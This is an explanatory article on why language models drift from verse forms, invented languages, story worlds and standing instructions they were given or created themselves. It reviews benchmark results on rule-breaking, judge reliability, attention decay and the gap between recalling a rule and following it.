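# Why language models drift from rules and styles they invented

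## What does it mean for a model to drift from its own rules?

Drift is a measurable change in a language model's behaviour, over a series of outputs, away from a stated rule, style or persona. An output is one piece of text that the model produces, such as a reply, a poem or a chapter. A large language model is a program that continues text. ChatGPT and Claude run on language models that OpenAI and Anthropic have trained further to reply as an assistant. People ask such models to answer questions and also to invent things, such as a verse form or the history of an imaginary country. In *ConlangCrafter*, Alper, Yanuka and colleagues (2025) had a model build, in several steps, whole languages with their own sounds and grammar, and aimed to make each language internally consistent. It is harder for a model to keep following the rules of its invention afterwards than to create it.

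An invented case will serve as an illustration. A user asks a model for a new verse form, and the model writes down four rules. Every poem has seven lines. No line uses the first person. Each line contains one colour word, and the last line opens with the poem's first word. The first poem also has a flat, reporting tone, which none of the rules mentions:

> Grey buses wait outside the clinic.  
> A man in a brown coat reads the timetable.  
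> The ticket machine has a red button.  
> Somebody has left a blue glove on the wall.  
> The white line along the kerb needs paint.  
> A green bin is full.  
> Grey water runs to the drain.

The user likes it and asks for nineteen more. By the fourteenth, the model might produce eight lines that begin "Silver light whispers over our street".

Such a series can show three symptoms: repetition, broken rules and reversion. Repetition might mean that the sixth, ninth and eleventh poems all open with "Grey" and mention a bus. This breaks no rule, since the form allows repeated openings, but the model is reusing a few words and images instead of inventing new ones. Broken rules are easier to see, and a short program could find the eighth line or the word "our". Reversion is drift that ends in the default style, the way a model writes without instructions or examples to follow. It is the hardest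 of the three to score in this example, because the flat tone was never a rule. The symptoms can also overlap. The "our" in the fourteenth poem breaks the ban on the first person and is also part of the warmer tone. A program that checked only lines and colours could pass all twenty poems even if the tone changed completely.

Drift also implies a comparison over time. If the first poem had been eight lines long, the model would have failed to follow its own form, but it would not have drifted from it.

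### How a model produces text

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it uses the context, which is all the text it can read at that point, to compute a probability for every possible next token, written P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}). The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the context and repeats the step, so a poem of eighty tokens takes eighty steps. The rules of the verse form are a few sentences earlier in the same context and aren't held anywhere separate. Everything else in the context, which by the fourteenth poem includes thirteen earlier poems, also affects the probabilities and can outweigh the rules.

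The context usually begins with text that the user did not write. Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a guide to the company's coding tool, describes the system prompt as core instructions on behaviour, tool use and formatting that load first and are never shown to the user.

How strongly each part of the context counts depends on the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Pretraining fits the weights to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant with its own default character, and seems to make its writing less varied. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026) cites earlier analyses in which common post-training methods improved problem solving but reduced diversity across outputs.

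Their own study illustrates a default style with 1.1 million English poems by 16 models, across 15 poetic forms and 248 subjects. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. The Ministral 3 models opened 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". Some habits belong to a single model family. The Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, depending on the model's size, while no other model used it in more than 2%. The models have far larger vocabularies than these habits suggest, but the most common 1% of content words made up between 46% and 62% of all content-word uses in a model's poems, against about 25% in a collection of published human poems. The comparison is rough because that collection has only 1,442 poems and a different mix of forms and subjects. All 16 models answered the same 70,680 prompts, writing one poem for each with no series to continue,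 so the figures describe the default style but don't show how a series of poems moves towards it.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (2024) found that two earlier models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, leaned by default towards rhymed quatrains in iambic metre, the first-person plural, and words such as "heart" and "whispers". These habits sometimes appeared even when the prompt asked for something else. The "whispers" and "our" in the invented fourteenth poem are based on these findings.

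*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) prompted three models, from the DeepSeek, GPT and Gemini families, to be sarcastic or cold, and tracked how each style changed over a conversation. The sarcasm grew less adversarial, especially with DeepSeek and GPT, and the cold manner grew warmer and more human-like in all three. The study also compared each styled conversation with the same model's default behavior and found that the two converged. This comparison helps distinguish reversion from fluctuation, in which a style changes from turn to turn without getting closer to the default.

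### What carries over from one poem to the next

The model's weights stay the same between the first poem and the second, so the first can affect the second only through the context. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* describes each reply in an ordinary chat as text that "becomes part of a future input". The software also stores internal states, the intermediate numbers that the model computed for earlier tokens, to avoid computing them again. These may well encode something about tone that the written rules don't express. But the same model would compute the same numbers from the same text, apart from rounding, so they hold no memory independent of the text.

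A model can therefore easily lose a choice that it never writes into the text. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with a word-guessing game in which the host picks a secret word and answers guesses about its letters. It treats a chat assistant as a rule π that draws each reply y_t from π(· | H_{t−1}, x_t), where H_{t−1} is the public conversation so far and x_t is the newest message. Suppose that two words still fit the board and the player guesses a letter that only one of them contains. The host should answer yes if the secret is that word and no if it is the other. But the conversation is identical in both cases, so the assistant's reply has the same distribution and cannot be reliably correct in both.

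The proof assumes that the secret could have been different while the conversation stayed the same, so it doesn't apply to a model that always settles on the same word after the same opening. Baldelli and colleagues tested how models behave in practice by stopping games partway and copying the conversation into parallel branches. In one branch they asked for the secret, and in each of the others they asked whether it was a particular word that fitted the board. A consistent host would confirm its own word and reject the rest. Standard chat models failed this test at every size, as did systems that retrieve old text from a memory store. Giving the model a private notepad that it could update restored consistency.

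Many models now write hidden reasoning before they reply. Baldelli and colleagues' assumption that chat services discard this reasoning between turns is partly out of date. According to OpenAI, its models released before GPT-5.6 discarded it by default, while GPT-5.6 models read the available reasoning from earlier turns. If the model in the example had noted "keep the tone flat" in its reasoning, it could now use that note when writing the second poem. If it never spelled out the tone, the poems would be the only record of it.

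Long sessions can also lose text through compaction, which replaces a long context with a summary so that the session can continue. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a summary that the model itself writes to replace the older turns. Developers can keep recent turns word for word, and can write their own summary instructions when the default summary drops something that a later turn needs. In the simplest setup, only the summary and the next request go forward, and Anthropic says the model "thinks afresh" from there. OpenAI's version is harder to inspect because it produces an encrypted item, which OpenAI says carries forward "key prior state and reasoning" in a form that people aren't meant to read. Something other than plain words may therefore survive, but people outside the company can't easily check whether that includes a poem's tone. A new chat has none of the earlier text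 unless somebody saved it and supplies it again.

The four written rules would probably come through a summary intact, since they are already short sentences. But the model would have to infer the flat tone again from whatever poems remained, and if those poems had already become warmer in tone, they would be poor evidence of how the series started.

Models have not been especially good at inferring a style from samples. *Bits of Grass* (Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could write poems in the style of specific authors. Even with 17 sample poems, as many as would fit in the prompt, the models did not produce the style without further training. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) tested the imitation of everyday writers. Each model received samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by that person, then had to write that text in the person's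 style. This fixed the content so that the comparison could focus on style, and the study concluded that models still struggle. Both studies used human authors, and the models in *Bits of Grass* are now very old. A model might well continue its own style more easily than someone else's.

### Self-set rules and given rules

Much of the research on whether models follow instructions concerns rules that a user or experimenter supplies. A self-set rule, which the model proposes and then has to keep, tends to be weaker in several respects.

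A rule that a model invents is often vague from the start. "One colour word per line" leaves open whether "rust" is a colour word and whether a line may have two. A user who had asked for the rule would probably have answers in mind, but the model that proposed it may not have stated any in the text. It can then settle these questions differently in each new poem without clearly breaking the rule.

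The rule also appears in a message the model wrote itself. Chat systems label every message with a role, which affects how much an instruction in it is supposed to count. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions by source, from the company's own fundamental rules down through developers and users. The model's own earlier messages come at the bottom, under "No Authority", together with tool results and quoted text. A sentence about colour words therefore has more authority when the user writes it than when the model does. One likely reason for the low ranking is that developers can insert "assistant" messages the model never wrote. Such text should count as an instruction only if a higher-ranked source delegates authority to it. A request like "write twenty poems in this form" arguably does that for the four rules, but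 whether it does so for the tone depends on how one reads "this form". OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match the document, and other companies may rank messages differently.

A model that proposed a rule also has no outside checker unless someone provides one. *Drift No More?* (2025) includes a conversation in which a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, had to keep to fixed constraints while later turns introduced conflicting style requests. It exceeded the word limit on the second and third turns, then complied again on the fourth, when a reminder restated the original constraints. GPT-4.1 kept to them throughout under the same conditions. The experimenters had the original list and knew when to repeat it, but the user who asked for twenty poems may have forgotten the rule about the last line by the tenth.

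A model that can state a rule does not necessarily follow it. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) compared the safety policies that models reported for themselves with what they did. Four models all claimed that they would unconditionally refuse requests for advice about poisoning animals, but their consistency scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.72 when the test included paraphrases and further harmful variants. This is a related problem, but it reveals little about drift. A reported safety policy describes habits that training has already formed, so it can be wrong from the start. When a model invents a verse form, it sets the rules before there are any poems for them to describe.

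### Drift and deliberate development

A model's style can change for good reasons, just as poets change their forms on purpose. Suppose a model is writing a series of poems under a rule of one colour word per line. If the user and the model agree before the eleventh poem to use two, and all the remaining poems do, the form has developed. If a second colour word appears in a line of the eleventh poem and is gone by the twelfth, while the written rule hasn't changed, the model has drifted. An explanation given after the slip is weak evidence that the change was deliberate, because a model can produce a plausible reason for almost any change. Neither case involves a change to the model's weights, unlike the degradation of models trained on their own output.

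*Creating a digital poet* (Tohar, Hayat and Leshem, 2026) describes an unusually long effort to develop a model's poetic style, a seven-month workshop in Hebrew with GPT-4 that left its weights unchanged. In each session the researchers introduced a poetic principle, had the model draft poems under it, criticised the drafts and asked for revisions. The model then summarised the principle for later sessions, so what it had learned was kept as text that could go back into the context. It acquired a pen name, Naomi Efron, and what the researchers describe as a distinctive and coherent style. Fifty humanities students and graduates could not tell its poems from those of established poets. They labelled 52% of the model's poems as human, and 54% of the human ones.

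That result measures how human the poems seemed, not how steadily the style held. The researchers had asked for 30 poems with a bare request and then selected 18 for the test, partly to reduce near-duplicates, which suggests that the model still repeated itself. They also failed to teach the model consistent rhyme and metre, which they tentatively attributed to the gap between predicting the next word and planning ahead. A general inability to rhyme is very unlikely to be the cause, at least in English and in newer models, because every model Matthews and Hamilton tested used thousands of distinct words in rhyming pairs. But Matthews and Hamilton did not check whether the poems kept to their forms, and a model that can find a rhyme may still fail to keep a rhyme scheme from one poem to the next.

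## How often do models break rules they have invented?

The rate depends heavily on the kind of rule. Alper and colleagues had models invent a language and then translate ten short sentences into it. Between 46% and 79% of the translations had at least one error when judged against the language's own description. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had models write long stories with invented people, places and events. The most consistent model averaged about one detected contradiction in every eleven stories. These tests come closest to measuring how often models break their own rules, but neither follows a model through a series of separate works.

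### Translating into an invented language

In the simplest version of the language test, the model had to respond to a single prompt by writing down the language's sounds, its grammar and at least 100 words, and then translating sentences such as "The big dog is sleeping" and "I do not see three cats". It could add words and rules to fill gaps in the description if they fitted the rest. OpenAI's o3, which had no part in the writing, then compared each translation with the description and listed the inconsistencies.

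In the full system, the model writes the sounds, then the grammar, then the word list, with the earlier stages in its context. For the sounds and the grammar, it first draws up a checklist of ten features with five options each, and a random number generator picks the options. The result then goes through a critic-editor loop, in which the same model rereads the text as a critic, lists contradictions and gives a score out of ten, then rewrites the text as an editor. The loop repeats until the score is high enough or ten rounds have passed. The translations go through the same loop.

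| Model | Fully consistent translations, single prompt | Fully consistent translations, full system | Diversity, single prompt | Diversity, full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 38% | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32% | 54% | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21% | 39% | 0.35 | 0.56 |

The figures come from 16 to 24 languages per model. The gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.29), but the gains for the other two models are less likely to be (p ≈ 0.02 and 0.01).

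Diversity here is the average share of 16 basic features, such as word order, on which two of a model's languages differ. Alper and colleagues computed the same score for 1,874 natural languages and got 0.43. The languages from a single prompt were therefore more alike than real ones, which looks like a default style in grammar. The full system's languages were more varied than real ones, yet more consistent than those from a single prompt.

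About half of the gain in consistency seems to come from checking. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, writing in stages raised the share of flawless translations from 32% to 40%, the random choice of features raised it to 43%, and the critic-editor loop raised it to 54%. Each figure has a standard error of about five points, so the smaller steps may be noise. It is also unclear whether an unusual language is harder to keep consistent. In a separate comparison without the loop, the random choice of features was associated with a lower rate, 43% against 59%. The same comparison tested higher sampling temperatures, which make unlikely tokens more likely to be picked. Without the random choice of features, consistency fell from 59% at the lowest temperature to 25% at the highest, so some broken rules may result from chance in token sampling.

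A long conversation cannot explain the failures in the full system. The model translated each sentence in a separate request, with the whole description in its context but none of its other translations. Even the best model produced a flawed translation 46% of the time, although it had no earlier turns to lose track of and no earlier mistakes to copy. In the single-prompt version, the model wrote the grammar and all ten translations in one output, so a mistake in one sentence was in the context for the next and could be copied. This may explain part of the gap between 32% and 54%.

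Strictly speaking, then, the full system's failures aren't drift, because they don't depend on how much the model has already written in the language. Over a long series, though, such failures can look like drift. Suppose a model keeps all its rules in 95% of its poems, however many it has written before. The chance that twenty poems in a row break no rules is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so a user would probably find a broken rule somewhere in the series, even though the twentieth poem was no more likely to fail than the first.

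### What the errors look like

Alper and colleagues print one language in full. Some of its consonants are ejectives, written with an apostrophe, as in kʼ. Adjectives normally come before the noun, but they follow a noun that contains an ejective. The model contradicted itself on this rule before it translated any sentences. Its grammar gives *jɔkʼɔ*, "dog", as an example of a noun with no ejective and places "small" in front of it, while its word list marks the same word as containing an ejective and triggering the rule.

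Another rule limits which vowels may follow sounds such as ⁿd. The word list includes a verb for "sleep" and a noun for "river" that break this rule, both labelled "irregular". The grammar doesn't provide for exceptions to this rule, and a model can attach that label to any mistake. Still, real languages have irregular words, so a generous reader could accept these as deliberate. The translation of "The big dog is sleeping" contains a clearer error, introducing *hoto* as a new verb meaning "to be" although the word list already defines it as "man".

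The judge graded cases like these as consistent, mostly consistent or inconsistent. One minor flaw ruled out the top grade, and only the top grade counted towards the percentages. The best model's 54% is therefore the share of translations in which the judge found not even a minor flaw, and the share that a speaker of the language could understand would be higher. Two doctoral students in linguistics graded 200 translations from one model on the same scale. Their average grades tracked the judge's fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.68) but tended to be more lenient. The students could see the judge's verdicts, because grading from scratch had taken too long in a pilot, so this agreement is probably somewhat inflated. They agreed with each other only moderately (κ = 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

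### When a person sets the grammar

These failures might have little to do with who invented the rules. For *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs*, Taguchi and Sproat (2026) built a similar system called IASC, but a person specified the grammars in their experiments. The model had to rework 45 English sentences to fit each of nine grammars, keeping the English words but reordering them and adding labels for features such as case and tense. In preliminary trials, models struggled to apply a whole grammar in one pass, so the main experiments changed one feature at a time.

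Taguchi and Sproat scored word order and grammatical labels together, where 0 is perfect and higher scores mean more errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54, which improved to 15 when it also received a summary of the grammar and four worked examples at the end. With the same help, GPT-5 improved from 46 to 35, while the much weaker GPT-4o-mini stayed near 69. When asked to put "The children played in the park" into the most unusual of the nine grammars, GPT-4o-mini reversed the English words, producing "park the in played children the".

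Three models made no word-order errors in two grammars that put the verb first and the subject second, an order that many real languages use. They did worse with rare orders, though moving the object to the front of a sentence is in principle no harder than moving the verb. The correlation between rarity and errors was weak (r = 0.29), and each result comes from a single run.

Models can also break rules they didn't invent. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), models wrote stories of about 20 sentences in a new language, using word parts from the prompt, and none followed the supplied rule perfectly. Nobody seems to have measured how much the source of a rule matters by giving a model the same grammar twice, once as its own invention and once as a user's instruction.

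### Contradictions in long stories

*Lost in Stories* introduced ConStory-Bench, a set of 2,000 prompts that each ask for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. The prompts supply a situation or a plot, and the model has to invent most of the details. Many of these details act as rules the model has set for itself. If a story establishes that a single major spell exhausts the caster, a character who effortlessly casts three breaks that rule. The judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, looks for pairs of passages that contradict each other and quotes both. The main score is the number of errors per 10,000 words, averaged over a model's stories.

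| Model | All errors per 10,000 words | World rules and setting | Narration and style | Average words per story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 0.113 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 9,050 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.305 | 0.029 | 0.015 | 5,584 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 0.043 | 0.004 | 8,929 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.537 | 0.047 | 0.068 | 6,237 |
| MiniMax-M1-80k | 3.447 | 0.376 | 0.004 | 1,442 |
| LongAlign-13B-64k | 3.664 | 0.123 | 0.002 | 1,624 |

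The two worst scores, from MiniMax-M1-80k and LongAlign-13B-64k, are high partly because both models wrote far less than the prompts asked for. The score is a rate per 10,000 words, so one contradiction in a 1,000-word story counts as ten. MiniMax-M1-80k averaged 0.38 errors per story, almost the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.37, but Claude's stories were six times as long.

Most errors concerned facts and timelines, such as a character's age or the date of an event. Errors in world rules and setting, a category that also covers geography and social customs, were a small share of the total for every model. Style errors were even rarer for most models. They had almost no correlation with the other categories, whereas factual errors tended to occur in the same stories as errors about characters and the world. A model may therefore keep its facts consistent while its tone changes, or the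 reverse. Most models also made more errors when the prompt gave only a minimal setup than when it supplied an opening, an outline or an ending. This could be because models contradict their own inventions more than they contradict supplied facts, but the prompts also differed in other ways.

Li and colleagues found that the number of errors grew roughly linearly with story length. The correlation was very strong for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (r = 0.97) and weaker for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (r = 0.48). Linear growth means a roughly constant number of errors per word. If models became steadily worse at keeping to their worlds, that rate should rise as the story goes on. However, the result comes from comparing shorter stories with longer ones, and a model may write longer stories for different kinds of prompt, which could also affect the number of errors.

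The positions of the errors don't suggest a steady decline either. Li and colleagues place most contradictions between 40% and 60% of the way through a story, although their averages for seven kinds of error lie mostly between 34% and 49%. When a story contradicted a core rule of its world, the rule appeared 24% of the way through on average and the contradiction at 39%. This is earlier than one might expect. If each contradiction connected two random points in a story, the later one would fall two-thirds of the way through on average, because later passages have more earlier facts to contradict. Perhaps models use most of their rules early on. The judge may also read the last chapters less thoroughly.

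Some evidence suggests that models break their rules where the next word is harder to predict. Li and colleagues measured this with entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where the pᵢ are the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain choice has 0. In two small Qwen3 models, passages that contained errors had an average entropy 12% and 19% above that of the whole text. Li and colleagues go too far in concluding that "the model does not err unknowingly". Names, dates and numbers are hard to predict even when they are correct, and they are also where factual contradictions occur. High entropy could be a useful signal to check a passage, but it doesn't show that the model has detected a conflict.

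### How much the judge misses

To test the judge, Li and colleagues had a model plant 1,000 errors in 200 stories. The judge found 55% of them, and 88% of the errors it reported were real. It found 57% of the planted errors about the world but only 35% of those in narration and style, so the very low style figures are the least reliable. Two professional web novelists found only 14% or 17% of the errors, depending on which published figure one uses. But they earned a dollar a story and finished all 200 in two days, so their results are a weak guide to what a careful reader could find. The judge also reports errors that aren't there, because it can't distinguish a contradiction from a deliberate surprise.

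If the judge misses natural errors as often as planted ones, GPT-5's true rate would be nearer 0.2 than 0.1 per 10,000 words. The scoring lowers the figures further. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) points out that the released code for ConStory-Bench counts how many of 19 kinds of error a story contains, so a story that breaks its magic system five times gets the same score as one that breaks it once.

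Wan and Chen also tested newer models by having each write a story of about 10,000 words in a single output. GPT-5.6 Luna had 5.4 kinds of error per 10,000 words and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 6.2. Counting every contradiction separately raised the rates to 8.0 and 9.3. A stricter judge is a much more likely explanation for these high rates than GPT-5.6 Luna being almost 50 times less consistent than GPT-5.

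A second study of newer models supports this. *ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also ran ConStory-Bench on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and found about 1.1 errors per 10,000 words in stories with a target of 3,000 words. If the rate per word is roughly constant, longer stories alone shouldn't raise it to 6.2. But *ConWriter* used only 20 prompts, and its results vary erratically. When the target rose from 3,000 to 6,000 words, Grok-4-Fast's error rate fell from 1.4 to 0.5, while Qwen3-32B's rose from 0.5 to 1.2. ConStory-Bench is useful for comparing models within one study, but its absolute rates are not very informative, and it cannot yet show whether the models of 2026 stay more consistent with the worlds they invent than those of 2025.

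Very long stories are even harder to judge. When Wan and Chen tested an earlier version of their writing system, the measured error rate fell by about 40% between 20,000 and 50,000 words, and by about 40% again between 50,000 and 100,000. They think it fell because the judge could not list every contradiction in such a long text. They now have the judge report only errors in roughly the last 10,000 words, which it checks against all the earlier text. The same problem could hide a rising error rate in any study that asks a judge to read a whole novel at once.

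### Why the two tests differ so much

Gemini 2.5 Pro took both tests, so its results can be roughly compared. The ten sentences in the language test contain 53 English words, and with the full system the model got about 4.6 sentences wrong. That is nearly 900 flawed sentences per 10,000 words, compared with 0.3 contradictions per 10,000 words in its stories. Even if the judge missed nine out of ten contradictions, that would explain only a factor of ten in the difference.

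Much of the rest probably comes from how often each task uses a rule. Every word in an invented language has to follow its sound rules, and most sentences also involve word order, verb endings or prefixes, and the word list. A story can mention a law of magic in one chapter and never need it again. A model writing a story can also avoid a rule by keeping the wizard out of the scene, whereas a model translating into an invented language has to translate the sentence it was given.

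Familiarity must matter too. A model has been trained on a lot of English fiction, and ordinary storytelling habits will keep most characters alive and most cities in place without using any special rules. But its training data contains no sentences in a language it has just invented, and its habits from real languages may well conflict with that language's rules.

The judges' tasks also differed. For the languages, o3 checked one short translation against an explicit description, and any flaw counted. For the stories, o4-mini had to infer the rules from thousands of words before it could detect a violation. It would probably have found more violations if each model had first listed the laws of its world.

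A verse form with four written rules probably lies somewhere in between. It is in English, which helps, but every poem uses all four rules, and a reader can check each one in seconds. Its failure rate per poem could therefore be much higher than you would expect from the story figures.

### The missing test

No published study seems to have had a model invent a style and write many separate works in it, then scored each work against the original rules. The Hebrew poetry workshop with GPT-4 was similar, but it measured whether readers took the poems for human work. ConStory-Bench looks for shifts of style within a single story. The language test deliberately ignored consistency across outputs. Its two linguists were told that different translations did not need to agree with one another, so a model could invent two different words for "garden" and both could pass. Nobody seems to have repeated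 the language test with models from 2026.

Such a study would need a comparison that none of these tests includes. The same model would write twenty poems in one long conversation and one poem in each of twenty fresh conversations that start with only the four rules and the first poem. Errors equally common in both sets would reflect the model's ordinary failure rate. If errors became more common only in the long conversation, the earlier poems would be the likely cause.

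## Does the model forget the rule, or stop applying it?

A model that breaks a rule can usually still state it. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) gave seven models a standing rule at the start of a conversation and collected 79 later replies that failed their test. When asked for the rule at the same point in the conversation, the models restated it in 70 of those cases. A model can therefore fail to follow a rule in its next output (compliance) even when it can restate the rule if asked (recall). The study has serious weaknesses, but its best-controlled part also suggests this.

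An older explanation is that a rule loses influence as more text accumulates around it. This could happen even if the model can still recall the rule, because the sentence stating it may have little effect while the model writes a poem but a large effect while it answers a question about its rules.

### Attention decay

Current language models combine information from earlier tokens through many units called attention heads. For each new token, a head gives every earlier token a score and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. A token with a tiny share contributes little to that head's output.

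Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, proposed that models follow their system prompts less as a conversation goes on because the prompts receive a shrinking share of attention. (This is a different Li from the lead author of *Lost in Stories*.) They had two copies of the same model talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt from a set of 100. One prompt might be "Always reply in French". To measure compliance at a given round, they replaced the partner's message in that round with a test question, such as what the model does in London as a tourist, and had the model reply again. A short program then scored the new reply. For the French prompt, it estimated the probability that the reply was in French.

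Over 200 conversations, LLaMA-2-chat-70B drifted significantly from its instructions within eight rounds. GPT-3.5 drifted less but still lost about 10%. The LLaMA model also began to follow its partner's instruction, which it could only have picked up from the partner's replies. Both models are very old, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. The proposed mechanism is more general, because current models still use attention.

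Li and colleagues looked for that mechanism in a smaller model, LLaMA-2-7B, by adding up the shares of attention that went to all the system prompt's tokens. In the attention head they plotted, this total stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply before the next reply. They called this decline "attention decay."

### What dilution predicts

The simplest version of the idea is dilution, in which the rule's share falls because there are more tokens to share with. An invented example with a single head shows the arithmetic. Suppose the context has N tokens, of which r belong to the rule, and the head scores each rule token b points higher than every other token. Scores turn into shares through the exponential function, so the rule's total share is

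share = r·e^b / (r·e^b + N − r)

With a rule of 50 tokens, this gives:

| Score advantage b | Share at N = 1,000 | Share at N = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 89% | 27% |
| 8 | 99% | 88% |

At a fixed advantage of 2, the rule's share of attention falls to nearly zero in the longer context. But an advantage of 5 in the longer context gives the rule almost the same share as an advantage of 2 in the shorter one. The advantage has to grow only with the logarithm of the context length, and training could plausibly produce attention heads that score instructions highly enough. Models can therefore offset dilution, so it doesn't have to make every rule fade.

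The formula also suggests that dilution is a poor explanation for drift in a short series if a long system prompt comes first. In the earlier example of an invented verse form, the rules take up about 50 tokens and each poem about 80. If b is 2 and there is no system prompt, the rules' share falls from about 79% when the model begins the second poem to about 18% when it begins the twentieth. If the chat service puts a 10,000-token system prompt before the conversation, the share falls only from 3.5% to 3.1% over the same poems. Such a small decline could not by itself explain why the model writes a good second poem and a bad fourteenth.

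Li and colleagues found plateaus and sudden drops in the system prompt's share of attention. If the head spread its attention evenly, that share would instead fall a little with every token, no matter who wrote it. They explain the pattern with a geometric argument about the vectors, or lists of numbers, that represent tokens inside the model. Tokens that the model writes itself stay within a narrow cone of directions around the system prompt, while another speaker's words add new directions and widen the cone. The proof covers a simplified transformer without its feed-forward layers, and it depends heavily on the assumption that attention never moves a vector out of the cone. It also accounts only for which directions occur in the context, not for how many tokens point in each.

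If the geometric account is right, a model's own poems should weaken the effect of its rules less than a talkative user's messages would. Twenty poems in one reply should also follow the rules more consistently than twenty poems that the user requests one at a time. Li and colleagues didn't test either prediction.

Split-softmax, a remedy tested in the same study, raises the system prompt's share of attention while the model is running and needs no further training. If the prompt's total share is π, split-softmax replaces it with π^k, where k is between 0 and 1, and scales down the other shares so that all the shares still add up to 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 5% becomes about 22%. Stronger settings (smaller k) improved compliance but lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

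Repeating the system prompt before the user's messages similarly lowered MMLU scores. When Li and colleagues compared the methods at about the same drop in MMLU score, split-softmax worked better early in the conversation and repetition worked better later, when drift is the bigger problem. A third method, which runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference, helped greatly in the first round but not in long conversations. To save computation, they ran these comparisons on only 20 pairs of system prompts.

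Split-softmax's success is weaker evidence than it might seem that attention decay causes drift. Extra attention to a system prompt should make a model follow it more closely whatever caused the drift. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their observations show only that attention decay and drift occur together.

### Testing recall and compliance separately

Zhu and Yuan's benchmark, StateTrack-Bench, tests forgetting more directly. Each conversation starts with one rule, such as replying in exactly three bullet points. The user then asks related questions that never repeat the rule, and some make it inconvenient to follow, for example by asking for the pros and cons of several approaches. At turn 3, 5, 7, 10 or 12, the researchers can split the conversation into two branches with the same history. The model gets the next ordinary question in one branch and a request to list its active instructions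 in the other. Because the branches are separate, restating the rule in the second can't remind the model to follow it in the first.

In the main test, Zhu and Yuan asked for the rule only after a failed reply. Each model produced 125 replies.

| Model | Replies that passed | Passed at turn 3 | Passed at turn 12 | Failed replies | Rule recalled after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | – |
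| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.4% | 96% | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 96.0% | 92% | 96% | 5 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 95.2% | 92% | 96% | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.4% | 100% | 96% | 7 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.4% | 92% | 88% | 12 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.4% | 64% | 54% | 47 | 43 |

The average pass rate hardly changed, from 90.9% at turn 3 to 90.0% at turn 12. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro fell by ten points or more, and ten points is two or three replies out of 25. Gemini also accounts for 47 of the 79 failures, so the overall recall rate of 88.6% mostly reflects its results. The other models recalled the rule after 27 of 32 failures, or 84%, with a 95% confidence interval from 68% to 93%.

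In these figures, a reply passed only if it both followed the rule and answered the immediate question, so some of the 79 failures may have been poor answers that kept the rule. In a follow-up that scored the two separately, DeepSeek-v4-Flash kept the rule in all ten of its replies but completed the task in only five.

The same follow-up contradicts the main result on recall. Gemini restated its rule in none of ten cases and Claude in one of ten, although Claude had followed the rule in six. In one example, Claude complied with a rule while refusing to state it. The published prompts place the rule in the system prompt, which a model may decline to disclose, and a refusal would count as forgetting. This could explain the low figures in the follow-up, but not why Gemini recalled the rule so readily in the main test. The published tables are also inconsistent. For example, GPT-5.4-mini has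 an overall pass rate of 98.4%, but its scores for the five kinds of rule average 89%.

A second follow-up is more convincing because programs checked whether the replies kept the rule. It left out Gemini and tested the other six models on 12 rules about numbers, format and logic. Compliance was 94% at turn 12, 96% at turn 30 and 90% at turn 50. Seven of the 72 replies at turn 50 broke their rule, but in all seven cases the model could still restate it. Five of the seven failures involved counting something within the reply itself, which is hard because the model has to keep track of its own text as it writes. For example, a model could perfectly remember a rule from the earlier follow-up, to end every reply with its exact word count, and still miscount.

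It's unclear whether long conversations made this worse. The difference between 94% and 90% is only three replies. In a separate pilot with 40 conversations, GPT-5.4 fell from 96% at turn 12 to 82.5% at turn 50, but it got 91.7% at both turns in the test scored by programs.

### What good recall leaves open

Zhu and Yuan conclude that the models had access to the rule and failed to apply it. Good recall shows that the rule was still available, but not how much it influenced the ordinary reply, because a head can score the same tokens very differently at different moments. A request to list all active instructions closely matches the text of a rule, so the advantage b might be 8, which would give the rule 88% of that head's attention even among 20,000 tokens. While the model is writing a line about buses, b might be 2 and the rule's share 1.8%. Dilution could therefore explain why a model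 recalls a rule when asked but doesn't follow it.

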